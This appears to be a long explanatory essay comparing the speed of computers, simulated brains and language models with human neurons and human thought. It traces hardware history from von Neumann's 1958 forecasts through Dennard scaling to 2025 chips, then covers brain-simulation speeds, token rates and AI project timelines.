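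Better ideas can shorten the tests too. Clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, and doctors need many patients to detect a small benefit. A trial usually needs only a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But he concedes that if AI found a way to double the human lifespan, people might not know within the ten years he considers, because those who took the treatment would not yet have lived long enough to show it.

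### Slow institutions beside fast minds

Institutions also add delays. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observes that companies, governments and academic fields seem slow compared with the people in them. If every member of an organisation were a fast AI, its meetings and approvals would speed up too, as they do among Hanson's ems, but any step that required a person to read, agree or sign would still be slow.

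In 2024 Amodei treated such delays mainly as a limit on how soon people would benefit. Two years later he was more worried that people would react too slowly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. He writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", but assumes this country takes only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. He does not explain the difference. Time spent waiting could account for it, since in the biology project thinking a hundred times faster made the work less than five times as fast.

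In the same essay, Amodei considers the argument that businesses will adopt AI slowly and so protect jobs for a long time. He agrees that adoption will take years in some places, but answers that this will "merely buy us time". Slow adoption can hold back a cure, but it also gives workers and governments longer to prepare.

Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Amodei recalls that Treebeard needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a hobbit needs one second, the hobbit is 86,400 times faster. A much smaller ratio would still cause trouble. While a legislature spends a year passing a law, an AI system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person has the equivalent of a century to look for ways around it.

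## What happened to chip speed, size and energy after 1958

The speed ratio has grown since the 1940s because machines became faster, and von Neumann forecast the start of this growth. In the part of his 1958 book on active components, he thought a switching time of a tenth of a microsecond was likely for transistors. He expected other devices, which he did not describe, to reduce this to between 10 and 1 nanoseconds "before another decade passes". He wrote this in 1955 or 1956, so the decade ended in about 1966.

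### Nanosecond circuits by 1964

Control Data's 6600, the fastest computer of its day, met the deadline in 1964. Its architect, Seymour Cray, needed a transistor that switched in less than 3 ns and could withstand the heat from hundreds of thousands of others packed around it. According to the Computer History Museum's *1961*, Cray gave Fairchild Semiconductor a $500,000 contract to develop it, and Jean Hoerni met the specification that year with a silicon transistor containing traces of gold. Thornton's book about the machine, *Design of a Computer* (1970), reports that its circuits took 3 to 5 ns each.

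IBM's System/360 Model 91 came slightly after the deadline but used similar circuits. IBM's manual (1968) gives their basic delay as less than 1.5 ns. *The IBM System/360 Model 91* (Anderson, Sparacio and Tomasulo, 1967) gives a switching time of less than 3 ns, or about 5 ns once the circuit is wired into the machine. All three figures fall within von Neumann's range. IBM's ordinary models, at 5 to 30 ns, were often slower than his range, so his forecast was right for the fastest computers and slightly early for the rest.

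Von Neumann was wrong about which device would reach nanosecond switching times, which engineers achieved with better transistors. The "other devices" he had in mind may have included a switching element based on microwave oscillations, for which he had applied for a patent in 1954.

At these speeds designers could no longer ignore the delay in the wires, as von Neumann had done in 1945. Thornton gives a delay of 1.3 ns per foot for the wiring inside a chassis, where a connection could be five feet long. A signal took 6.5 ns to travel that far, longer than it spent in the circuit that sent it. Between chassis, a signal took 25 ns to pass through a ten-foot cable and the circuits at its ends, a quarter of the machine's 100 ns cycle.

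### From 740 kilohertz to gigahertz

Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor, ran at up to 740 kilohertz, less than a tenth of the 6600's rate, but it needed only one chip with 2,300 transistors and half a watt of power. These figures come from *CPU DB*, in which Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues analyzed 790 processors from the following forty years.

Intel's 80386 ran at 16 megahertz in 1985, and the Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Faster transistors account for only part of this increase. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock rates had risen only as fast as gate speed, processors would have run at about 500 megahertz in 2012.

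The rest came from doing less in each cycle. Designers divided the work of an instruction into stages, like an assembly line, so a processor could start a new instruction before finishing the last. Shorter stages allow a faster clock. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a cycle lasted 60 to 90 standard inverter delays at the end of the 1980s and only 12 to 25 in 2003 and 2004.

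Anderson and colleagues had explained in 1967 why the number of stages can't keep increasing. Every stage needs a circuit to hold its result, which adds about one gate delay. More stages therefore make each instruction take longer from start to finish, and an instruction that depends on the previous one has to wait for it. The Model 91 had 11 or 12 circuit levels in a 60 ns cycle, about as few as the fastest processors of 2004. One version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30 stages.

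In October 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processor, the Core i9-14900KS, reached 6.2 GHz on its best cores. If clock rates had kept doubling as quickly as they did between 1985 and 2004, they would have passed 1,000 GHz by 2024.

### Why heat stopped the clock

A gate uses energy each time its output changes, because it has to charge or discharge the load connected to it. The energy is proportional to the load's capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt) and to the square of the supply voltage.

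In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its voltages by the same factor. A new generation of chips typically divides them by 1.4. Twice as many gates then fit into the same area, and each switches 1.4 times as fast. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by a factor of 2, so each switching event takes 2.8 times less energy. The heat from each square millimetre stays the same:

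2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.8 = 1

If the voltage stays where it is, the energy falls only by a factor of 1.4, and the heat doubles:

2 × 1.4 ÷ 1.4 = 2

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates in the same area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switching event | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Heat from the same area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

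After five generations at a fixed voltage, a 100-watt chip would give off 3,200 watts. Even with a fixed clock, it would give off more than 500 watts if all its gates stayed as busy as before.

The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor that is off holds back electrons with an energy barrier, but the electrons have a range of energies, and a few always get over it. That range depends on the temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows tenfold for every tenth of a volt taken off the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Thresholds were once around 0.8 volts, where the leakage was negligible. Lowering them to 0.3 volts would multiply it by 100,000.

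Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage would have made the gates slower, because a transistor's speed depends roughly on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Leakage began to affect the power consumption of whole chips in the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004, and from then on both voltages fell very slowly.

By then there was no spare cooling capacity. Designers had kept the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and raised clock rates much faster than gate speed. By Danowitz and colleagues' figures, power per square millimetre should have increased 200-fold from the 80386 to the Pentium 4. Circuits that switch off idle parts of the chip, and other savings, held the increase to about 32-fold. The National Research Council puts the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per processor, and Horowitz (2014) gives about 100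 watts if the fan has to be quiet enough for an office.

So manufacturers put several processors on each chip. The National Research Council cites Intel data in which power use rises with performance raised to the exponent 1.73, after excluding the effect of manufacturing improvements. At that rate, two processors that each use half the power run at about 67 per cent of the original speed. Together they do 34 per cent more work for the same heat, provided the work can be divided between them. A chain of steps that each depend on the one before can't be divided, so it takes about 50 per cent longer. Horowitz remarks that processor performance "continued to scale" because the industry now measured it as throughput.

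### Faster gates, slower wires

Gate delay kept falling after clock rates levelled off. Danowitz and colleagues found that gates were still getting faster in 2011, while designers went back to doing more in each cycle to save energy. The delay fell by a further factor of 3.4 between the 40-nanometre and 12-nanometre processes that Juneja and colleagues compare.

The gains are now smaller. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to start mass-producing its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC To Describe Next-Gen Transistors at IEDM* reports that they are only 14 to 15 per cent faster than the previous generation. Some of that speedup comes from better wiring. *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that changing the metal contacts alone made a ring of test gates run about 6 per cent faster.

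Wires have not kept pace because their resistance rises as they become thinner. The National Research Council points out that this gives several small processors another advantage, since the wires within each one are short. A signal can take several cycles to cross the whole chip, but it can cross in stages without slowing the clock.

### Von Neumann's table in 2025

The Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card released in 2025, is a convenient modern counterpart to von Neumann's transistor machinery. According to Nvidia, it has 92 billion transistors, a clock rate of 2.4 GHz and a maximum power of 575 watts. It fills about 1.7 litres, including its fans and heat sink. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, fills 1.5 litres and uses 20 watts.

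The card and the brain now have almost the same packing density, which was von Neumann's preferred measure of size. The comparison favours the brain because it counts the card's full 1.7 litres, of which the chip takes up less than a cubic centimetre. It excludes the rest of the computer, just as it excludes the heart and lungs that support the brain.

The table uses a neuron recovery time of 1.5 ms and a firing rate of one impulse a second. For the transistor's energy per action, I assumed that 1 to 10 per cent of the card's transistors switch in each cycle. The 1958 column uses von Neumann's figures, but its energy figure also assumes that the neuron fires once a second and the transistor is never idle. If the transistor instead acted 100,000 times a second, his 1949 average for a machine's parts, it would use 1,000 times as much energy per action as the neuron.

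| Measure | Neuron | Transistor in 2025 | Ahead in 1958 | Ahead in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per action, one gate | 1.5 ms | 3.24 ps | Transistor, 10,000 to 100,000 times | Transistor, 460 million times |
| Time per action, one clock cycle | 1.5 ms | 0.4 ns | Transistor, 10,000 to 100,000 times | Transistor, 3.6 million times |
| Length of the active part | 10 nm | 6 nm | Neuron, 1,000 times | About equal |
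| Volume, with surroundings | 17,000 cubic micrometres | 18,000 cubic micrometres | Neuron, 100 million to 1 billion times | About equal |
| Power | 0.23 billionths of a watt | 6.2 billionths of a watt | Neuron, 100 million times | Neuron, 27 times |
| Energy per action | 0.23 billionths of a joule | 0.026 to 0.26 millionths of a billionth of a joule | Neuron, 10 to 100 times | Transistor, 1 to 9 million times |

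The 6-nanometre length is that of laboratory transistors made by Intel and described in Semiconductor Digest. They are 45 nanometres apart, so the whole device is much larger than its active part.

Transistors now use less energy per action than neurons, and neurons no longer have an advantage in size. A neuron still uses less power, but only because it is idle most of the time. By von Neumann's figure of merit, neurons had a 10,000-fold lead in actions per litre. The graphics card now leads by a factor of 35,000 to 350,000, even if every neuron fires as fast as it can recover.

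### A neuron needs many transistors

These ratios still compare unequal things. A neuron combines signals from a thousand or more synapses, whose individual strengths change with learning, while a transistor in a logic circuit responds to a single input and has no memory of its own.

Storage alone shows the difference. The standard memory cell on a processor uses six transistors to hold one bit. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses and each takes one byte, each neuron would need an average of about 56,000 transistors just to store its connection strengths. TSMC reports a density of about 38 million bits per square millimetre for its 2-nanometre memory. At that density, storing the brain's synapses would take 21 square metres of silicon, or about 300 of the 30-centimetre wafers used to make chips.

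Counting signals at synapses also changes the energy comparison. At one impulse a second, the brain's 100 trillion synapses handle 100 trillion signals a second on 20 watts, or 0.2 trillionths of a joule per signal. The RTX 5090 performs 105 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second on 575 watts, or 5.5 trillionths of a joule per operation. By this measure the brain is 27 times more efficient. With very coarse 4-bit numbers, the card uses about a third of a trillionth of a joule per operation, nearly as little as the brain uses per signal, provided the data are already on the chip.

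Nobody knows how much of what a synapse does matters for thinking, so it is unclear which of these comparisons is fair. But a single transistor is certainly too simple to represent a neuron.

### Parallel machines after all

Von Neumann expected large, efficient computers to do things one after another, but this was already becoming less true in the 1960s. Cray's 6600 had ten arithmetic and control units that could work at the same time, and Thornton writes that a typical program kept at least two or three of them busy.

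Anderson and colleagues wanted IBM's Model 91 to be 10 to 100 times as fast as the IBM 7090, but better circuits and hardware gave them only a factor of four. The rest had to come from working on many instructions at once. The machine also predicted the outcome of a decision and prepared the instructions that would follow, before it was clear whether they would be needed. It reached the hundredfold gain on some scientific calculations, but only about tenfold when each instruction had to wait for an earlier result, which supports von Neumann's warning that not all serial work can be made parallel.

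The RTX 5090 has 21,760 arithmetic units that each complete an operation in every cycle. At the level of single components, it is more parallel than a brain. If 1 per cent of its transistors switch in a cycle, over 900 million switch at once, while about 86 million of a brain's neurons are in the middle of an impulse at any moment.

Von Neumann's prediction failed because his premise stopped being true. He reasoned that if elements are large and use a lot of power, a machine should have few of them, and the largest computers he knew had about 30,000. The graphics card has three million times as many. He also argued that small, energy-efficient elements are better suited to parallel work. That argument explains today's chips well, and the move to several slower processors in 2005 followed the same logic.

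### The wait for memory

He also expected computers to have more severe memory requirements than brains. In 1958 the main memory of a fast machine was five to ten times slower than its switching elements. The gap has since grown enormously.

| Machine | One gate | Clock cycle | Main memory | Memory time ÷ gate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's computer, 1958 | 1 microsecond | | 5 to 15 microseconds | 5 to 15 |
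| CDC 6600, 1964 | 3 to 5 ns | 100 ns | 1,000 ns | 200 to 330 |
| IBM Model 91, 1967 | 5 ns | 60 ns | 780 ns | 156 |
| Desktop computer, 2025 | about 3 ps | 0.2 ns | about 100 ns | about 30,000 |

The Model 91's memory time comes from Columbia University, and the gate delay in the 2025 row comes from Juneja and colleagues. Over these years gates became about 300,000 times faster, but main memory only 50 to 150 times faster.

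Thornton called memory "the dominating influence" on a large computer's cost and performance as early as 1970. He explained that larger memories are usually slower but cheaper per bit, so designers combine a little fast memory with a lot of slow memory. Von Neumann had described the same arrangement. The fast memory has to grow as processors speed up. Danowitz and colleagues use the rule that quadrupling the size of a cache halves the number of times a program fails to find its data there. By that rule, a processor with twice the clock rate needs four times the cache to spend the same share of its time waiting for data.

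That solution is becoming harder to apply. According to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, TSMC's standard memory cell was 0.021 square micrometres in both the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations, and shrank to 0.0175 in the 2-nanometre generation.

Today's chips are limited mostly by how fast data can move. The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, or 450 billion four-byte numbers. To reach its peak of 105 trillion operations a second, it has to perform more than 230 operations on each number it reads. A program that multiplies each number once and adds the result to a total runs at less than 1 per cent of the peak.

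Von Neumann was right that memory would severely constrain machines, though mostly for a different reason than he expected. He thought they would need extra room to store early results for later steps. Training a neural network does require this, because the program has to keep each layer's output until it adjusts the connections. But the greater constraint comes from storing data apart from the circuits that use them, which a brain does not do.

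### Faster logic in the laboratory

Some circuits are much faster than silicon transistors. The best known of these use Josephson junctions, in which a very thin barrier separates two superconductors. These circuits represent a 1 as a voltage pulse that lasts a few picoseconds. In 1999 Wei Chen and colleagues at Stony Brook University ran a simple superconducting circuit, which halves the frequency of its input, at up to 770 GHz.

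A processor needs long chains of such circuits, so it is much slower. In 2020 Koki Ishida and colleagues in Japan demonstrated a superconducting processor that ran at 32 GHz and used 6.5 milliwatts. That is about five times the peak clock rate of a fast desktop processor, but the superconducting processor handled only four-bit numbers.

The circuits work at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, where removing one watt of heat takes hundreds of watts or more of refrigeration power. The National Research Council considered cooling ordinary silicon chips to reduce leakage, and concluded that this is usually not worthwhile in small and medium-sized systems. It also warned that repeated cooling and warming makes machines harder to test, repair and keep reliable. Superconducting computers have the same problems at a much lower temperature.

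Superconducting circuits also lack compact memory. A Josephson junction and its wiring are much larger than a modern transistor, so a superconducting chip holds much less data, and fetching data from warm memory outside the refrigerator wastes the circuits' speed. IBM worked on a superconducting computer for more than a decade and gave up in 1983, when its engineers were still struggling to build fast enough memory and improvements in silicon had removed much of the expected advantage.

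## How fast simulated brains and AI systems run

A gate on a modern chip switches hundreds of millions of times faster than a neuron recovers after firing. Yet simulations of large pieces of brain on such chips run slower than the brain. AI systems, which do not copy neurons in any detail, write tens to thousands of times faster than people.

### Large simulations run slow

In 2013 Markus Diesmann, Abigail Morrison and colleagues simulated a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. According to RIKEN (2013), which housed the machine, 82,944 processors took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. The simulation therefore ran 2,400 times slower than real neurons.

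The team was testing its software rather than modelling a particular brain, and it connected the neurons at random. Scientific Computing World puts the network at 1 per cent of the size of the brain's. Memory was a large part of the difficulty. Gizmodo reports that each synapse took 24 bytes, so the synapses alone needed 250 trillion bytes.

K's successor, Fugaku, ran a smaller but far more detailed model in 2025. It represented a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The Allen Institute, which helped build it, says the model divides each branching neuron into many compartments and tracks the voltage and the flow of ions in each. Simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*.

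Fugaku's simulation ran closer to real time than K's, but it simulated fewer neurons once speed is taken into account. K simulated 1.73 billion neurons at 1/2,400 of their natural speed, equivalent to 720,000 neurons in real time. Fugaku managed the equivalent of about 280,000, although it is some 40 times as powerful. If both runs used most of their machines, each of Fugaku's detailed neurons needed about a hundred times as much computing as each of K's simple ones.

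Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain now look technically feasible. He also warned that running a model on a supercomputer does not make it "complete or accurate".

Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues in China used 14,012 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion simple neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses. The simulation ran roughly a hundred times slower than real time, which is the closest thing to a measured speed for a human-sized network.

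### A square millimetre at twenty times life speed

Much smaller networks do run faster than real neurons. In 2014 Tobias Potjans and Diesmann published a model of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex. It has 77,169 simple neurons and about 300 million synapses, according to *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024). A human brain has about a million times as many neurons.

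At first the model needed several minutes of computing for each second of activity. Research groups then competed to run it faster, and Senk, Kurth and colleagues collected the results in *Constructive community race* (2025). Kurth, Senk and colleagues ran the model faster than real time on a single conventional compute node in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021). The record run, in 2023, used 35 boards of FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task.

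| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion, simple | 82,944 processors | 1/2,400 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion, simple | 14,012 graphics processors | about 1/100 |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million, detailed | Supercomputer | 1/32 or slightly better |
| Cortical circuit, 2018 | 77,169, simple | 12 compute nodes | 0.4 |
| Cortical circuit, 2021 | 77,169, simple | 1 compute node | 1.5 |
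| Cortical circuit, 2023 | 77,169, simple | 1 graphics card | 3.7 |
| Cortical circuit, 2023 | 77,169, simple | 35 FPGA boards | 20 |

Some of the fast simulations save a great deal of memory by recomputing connections whenever they are needed, or by giving all synapses of one kind the same strength. These shortcuts preserve the overall statistics of the activity, but a network can't learn if it has nowhere to store changes to its synapses. Senk and colleagues want anyone who uses such a shortcut to declare it.

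At its record speed, the FPGA system simulates an hour of activity in three minutes. This speed is useful to people who study learning, which takes hours or days, and who often need the result of one simulation before they can design the next.

### Where the speed goes

The graphics card in the table, an Nvidia RTX 4090, can perform about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second. In one second of activity, the circuit's neurons fire about 250,000 times, and each impulse reaches nearly 4,000 synapses, for a total of 960 million signals. Running the circuit at 3.7 times biological speed, the card handled 3.5 billion signals a second. It could have performed over 20,000 operations per signal at that rate, though adding a signal to a neuron's total takes only one or two.

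Updating the neurons accounts for some of the difference. The program recalculates every neuron for each 0.1 ms of simulated time, whether or not a signal has arrived, which adds almost as many updates as there are signals. But each update takes only a few operations, so most of the 20,000 operations remain unexplained.

Most of the rest of the card's capacity is wasted. In one 0.1 ms step, about 25 neurons fire and their impulses produce 96,000 signals. The card has 16,384 arithmetic units, so each handles only about six signals and five neurons before all of them must wait for the next step. The neurons receiving the signals are also scattered across memory, which makes fetching their data slow.

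Starting each step also takes time. Senk and colleagues cite a minimum of 2.5 microseconds to start one piece of work on an Nvidia system. One of the simulators starts four pieces per step, which takes at least 10 microseconds. Since each step covers 100 microseconds of the network's time, this overhead alone limits the simulation to about ten times real time, however fast the arithmetic is.

Using many machines avoids some of these limits, but network delay between them becomes a problem. At a hundred times biological speed, each step has to finish within 1 microsecond. An older supercomputer network takes 5 microseconds to deliver a message, and a modern one takes about half a microsecond. Senk and colleagues think a hundredfold speed-up is achievable with specialised hardware and a fast enough network. A millionfold speed-up would leave 0.1 nanoseconds per step, a quarter of a clock cycle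 on a 2025 graphics card, so a clocked chip of this kind could not do it.

Large networks have plenty of work that can be done in parallel, but their size makes them hard to simulate. For mammalian brains, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) identifies memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power. It estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes about 100 trillion operations a second and 1 to 2 trillion bytes of memory. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processors can calculate that fast, but it has only 288 billion bytes of memory. The simulation would therefore need four to seven of these processors just to store the synapses, and they would have to exchange signals constantly.

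As with Turing's margin of safety, the hardware uses its speed advantage to process many synapses in turn. The RTX 4090 has about 16,000 arithmetic units to simulate 300 million synapses, which would all work at once in a brain.

None of these programs is a whole brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "emulation" only for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, and they count a model as whole-brain only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. The closest attempts are in small animals. Simulated worms reproduce some basic behaviours, and models of the entire fruit-fly brain have correctly predicted neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. The largest volume of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is one cubic millimetre. The speeds in the table are therefore those of networks of roughly the right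 size, and a faithful copy may need more computing or less.

### How much one neuron computes

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends partly on what a single neuron does. In a 2021 paper, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of a rat's pyramidal cell. The model cell received random inputs at more than a thousand synapses. The networks needed five to eight layers to match its output well.

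Much of the complexity came from one type of channel, the NMDA receptor. It lets current through only when the membrane's voltage is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch strengthen one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to reproduce the cell's behavior.

Based on an early version of this work, Carlsmith estimated that imitating one neuron this way takes about 10 billion operations a second. Imitating 86 billion neurons would take nearly 10²¹ operations a second, the peak output of about eight million RTX 5090s.

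That figure soon looked too high. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues described the ELM neuron, which matches the same cell model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the original network had millions. The multilayer network processes a long stretch of past inputs every millisecond, but the ELM neuron keeps a running memory that fades at several different rates. If it uses each of its numbers once per millisecond, a brain's worth of ELM neurons needs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, a thousandth of the earlier figure. The earlier figure was higher because the deep network was an inefficient way to imitate the cell.

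In 2024 Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, including Beniaguev and Segev, compared models of human and rat pyramidal cells and found the human ones harder to imitate, which raises the estimate again. All three studies imitated computer models of neurons, so any errors or omissions in those models affect the results.

Layers add time as well as computation, because each layer needs the previous layer's output. Suppose a seven-layer network that simulates a neuron has its own circuits, and each layer takes 100 nanoseconds. The network then takes 0.7 microseconds to simulate each millisecond of the neuron's activity, so it can run at most about 1,400 times faster than the neuron.

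### Neurons built as circuits

BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, avoids most of these delays by using an analogue circuit for each neuron instead of calculating the neuron's behaviour. The circuit's voltage rises and falls as a cell membrane's does.

The speed comes from the size of the parts. A membrane stores charge and also leaks it, and the time it takes to settle is its capacitance divided by its conductance, which measures how easily it leaks. Typical round values for a neuron and for a circuit on a chip are

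neuron: 200 picofarads ÷ 20 nanosiemens = 10 ms

chip: 2 picofarads ÷ 200 nanosiemens = 10 microseconds

The circuit stores a hundredth of the charge and leaks it ten times as readily, so it goes through the same changes a thousand times faster. No program updates the voltage step by step, and adding neurons does not slow the others down.

The current version, BrainScaleS-2, runs about a thousand times faster than biology. One chip has 512 neuron circuits and about 131,000 synapses. An older system used a whole silicon wafer, with 384 chips wired together, and ran ten thousand times faster than biology. Simulating a year of a neuron's activity takes under nine hours on BrainScaleS-2 and 53 minutes on the wafer.

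Of the measured speeds, these come closest to what Drexler had in mind, because every neuron has its own hardware, but the networks are small. The wafer's nearly 200,000 neuron circuits are enough for the square millimetre of cortex, but it has only about 44 million synapses and the model needs 300 million. Only a scaled-down version of the model fits, so Senk and colleagues left BrainScaleS out of their comparison.

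The circuits also simplify the biology. Most experiments treat a neuron as a single point with a threshold and some slow adaptation, without the branches that made the pyramidal cell so hard to imitate. Synaptic strengths have only a few bits of precision, with 64 levels in the newer chips. Manufacturing leaves small differences between analogue circuits, so users must calibrate them.

Impulses between neurons still travel as digital messages over shared wires, which have to handle the higher firing rate. A neuron that fires ten times a second in a brain fires 100,000 times a second on the wafer. The chips also can't easily slow down to match the outside world. If a network runs at a thousand times life speed, more than eight minutes of simulated time pass while a robot arm makes a half-second movement.

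### Tokens a second

Language models are much easier to time. They write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Large commercial models typically deliver about 50 to 150 tokens a second to one user. OpenAI reports more than 1,000 for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that it released in February 2026 and runs on Cerebras chips. The same month, the start-up Taalas announced a chip that produces about 17,000 tokens a second. The chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with the model's connection strengths built permanently into the silicon.

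Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* gives speeds of 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for comfortable narration. Adults read silently at around 240 words a minute.

| Human activity | Words a minute | Model at 100 tokens/s | Model at 1,000 tokens/s | Chip at 17,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 120 | 38 times faster | 380 times | 6,400 times |
| Speaking | 160 | 28 times | 280 times | 4,800 times |
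| Reading | 240 | 19 times | 190 times | 3,200 times |

Models take in text faster still, because they can process all the words of a document at once. A model that starts to answer ten seconds after receiving 100,000 tokens has processed them about 1,900 times as fast as a person, who would need over five hours to read them.

Writing is slower than reading because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each one requires a pass through all the model's layers in order. At 100 tokens a second, a model with 100 layers spends 0.1 ms on each layer. The 1.41 ms between the impulses of closely coupled neurons is 14 times as long, and Feldman's 5 ms step is 50 times as long. A 2.4 GHz chip goes through 240,000 clock cycles in 0.1 ms.

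Most of those cycles pass while the chip waits for data. In the simplest arrangement, it reads the whole model from memory for every token. An RTX 5090 needs 18 ms to read its full 32 gigabytes, so a model that fills the card can't generate more than about 56 tokens a second that way. Companies get higher speeds by spreading a model over many chips or by using only part of it for each token. The Taalas chip avoids the reading, but it can never run a different model.

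Companies also serve many users at once, because a chip that has fetched part of a model can apply it to dozens of conversations before fetching the next. This raises the total number of tokens the chip produces without making any single conversation faster.

Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If nine tokens in ten are reasoning, a model that generates 100 tokens a second delivers its answer at 450 words a minute, less than three times the pace of speech. People also think before they speak, but speaking rates don't include that thinking.

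### Ten bits a second

Words per minute is a crude measure. Zheng and Meister use bits of information per second, which also covers other kinds of behaviour. A typist at 120 words a minute types ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

Tasks that don't involve typing give similar rates. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, one champion studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and he took in about 12 bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is equivalent to 18 bits a second, and the record for memorising binary digits to 5. The rates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at about 30 to 50 bits a second.

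Their survey gives two rates for speech, about 13 bits a second for following a talk and 39 for speech in 17 languages. Much of the difference comes from how fully each calculation accounts for the predictability of language, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about three even for a single activity.

The method used to estimate a typist's information rate gives 375 bits a second for a model that produces 100 tokens a second, and 3,750 for one that produces 1,000. Zheng and Meister expected machines with "cognition at kilobits/s" to take over the roads once the last human driver retires, and language models already reach that rate in text.

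In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that slow fingers are not what holds the typist back, because people take in information for a task no faster than they put it out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control that keeps a person standing or walking, and that including it would give a much higher rate. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

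Angle estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that one missing part, describing the body's posture, takes about 465 bits a second by itself, more than the language model's 375. Angle works for Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and would benefit if people had more than 10 bits a second to transmit. But his point is fair, since a robot has to compute those movements and a program that only writes text does not.

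The measure also excludes anything that makes no difference to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist who presses a key slightly harder, which doesn't change the text and so adds nothing to the rate. The ten bits therefore measure useful results and show very little about how much work the brain did to get them. The same is true of the model's 375 bits, in which a wrong answer counts as much as a right one.

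### Eleven days and fifty workflows

Writing is often a small part of the time a whole task takes. A model generating 100 tokens a second writes a 10,000-token program in under two minutes, while a typist needs about 63 minutes. If the tests then take ten minutes to run, the model finishes in about 12 minutes and the person in 73. The model's speed advantage falls from 38-fold for the writing alone to about sixfold for the whole task.

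Published accounts of large AI projects usually give the calendar time. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, described how AI agents ported it in 11 days, with about 50 workflows running in parallel. If all 50 ran around the clock, they put in

11 × 24 × 50 = 13,200 hours

or more than six years of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. How fast each workflow was depends on how long a person would have needed, which is anyone's guess.

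| Time one engineer would need | Project's speed-up in calendar time | Speed of one workflow, hour for hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33 | 0.15 |
| 3 years | 100 | 0.45 |
| 10 years | 330 | 1.5 |

In the three-year case, the project finishes a hundred times sooner even though each workflow does less work per hour than the engineer. The gain comes from running 50 workflows around the clock. Workflows were probably faster than the last column suggests, because some must have spent hours waiting for tests, other workflows or Sumner. A workflow may also use several agents at once, which would make each agent slower than the table implies.

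Fifty engineers could not simply have done the same, because each would have had to learn the code and they would then have had to agree on how to divide it. Three years of work shared among 50 people rarely takes three weeks. Copies of one model divide work more easily, but they still have to wait when one part depends on another.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes time horizons for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Readers easily mistake this figure for speed, but a model with a four-hour horizon may need ten minutes or ten hours for a four-hour task. When the horizon doubles, the model can do longer tasks, and it may well take more time over them.

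Calculating a speed would also require the machine's running time. If the model takes 20 minutes on a task that takes a person four hours, it is 12 times faster when it succeeds. At its horizon it fails half the time, so it needs two runs on average, assuming that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. That reduces the speed-up to six times, and the time spent finding out which attempts failed would reduce it further.
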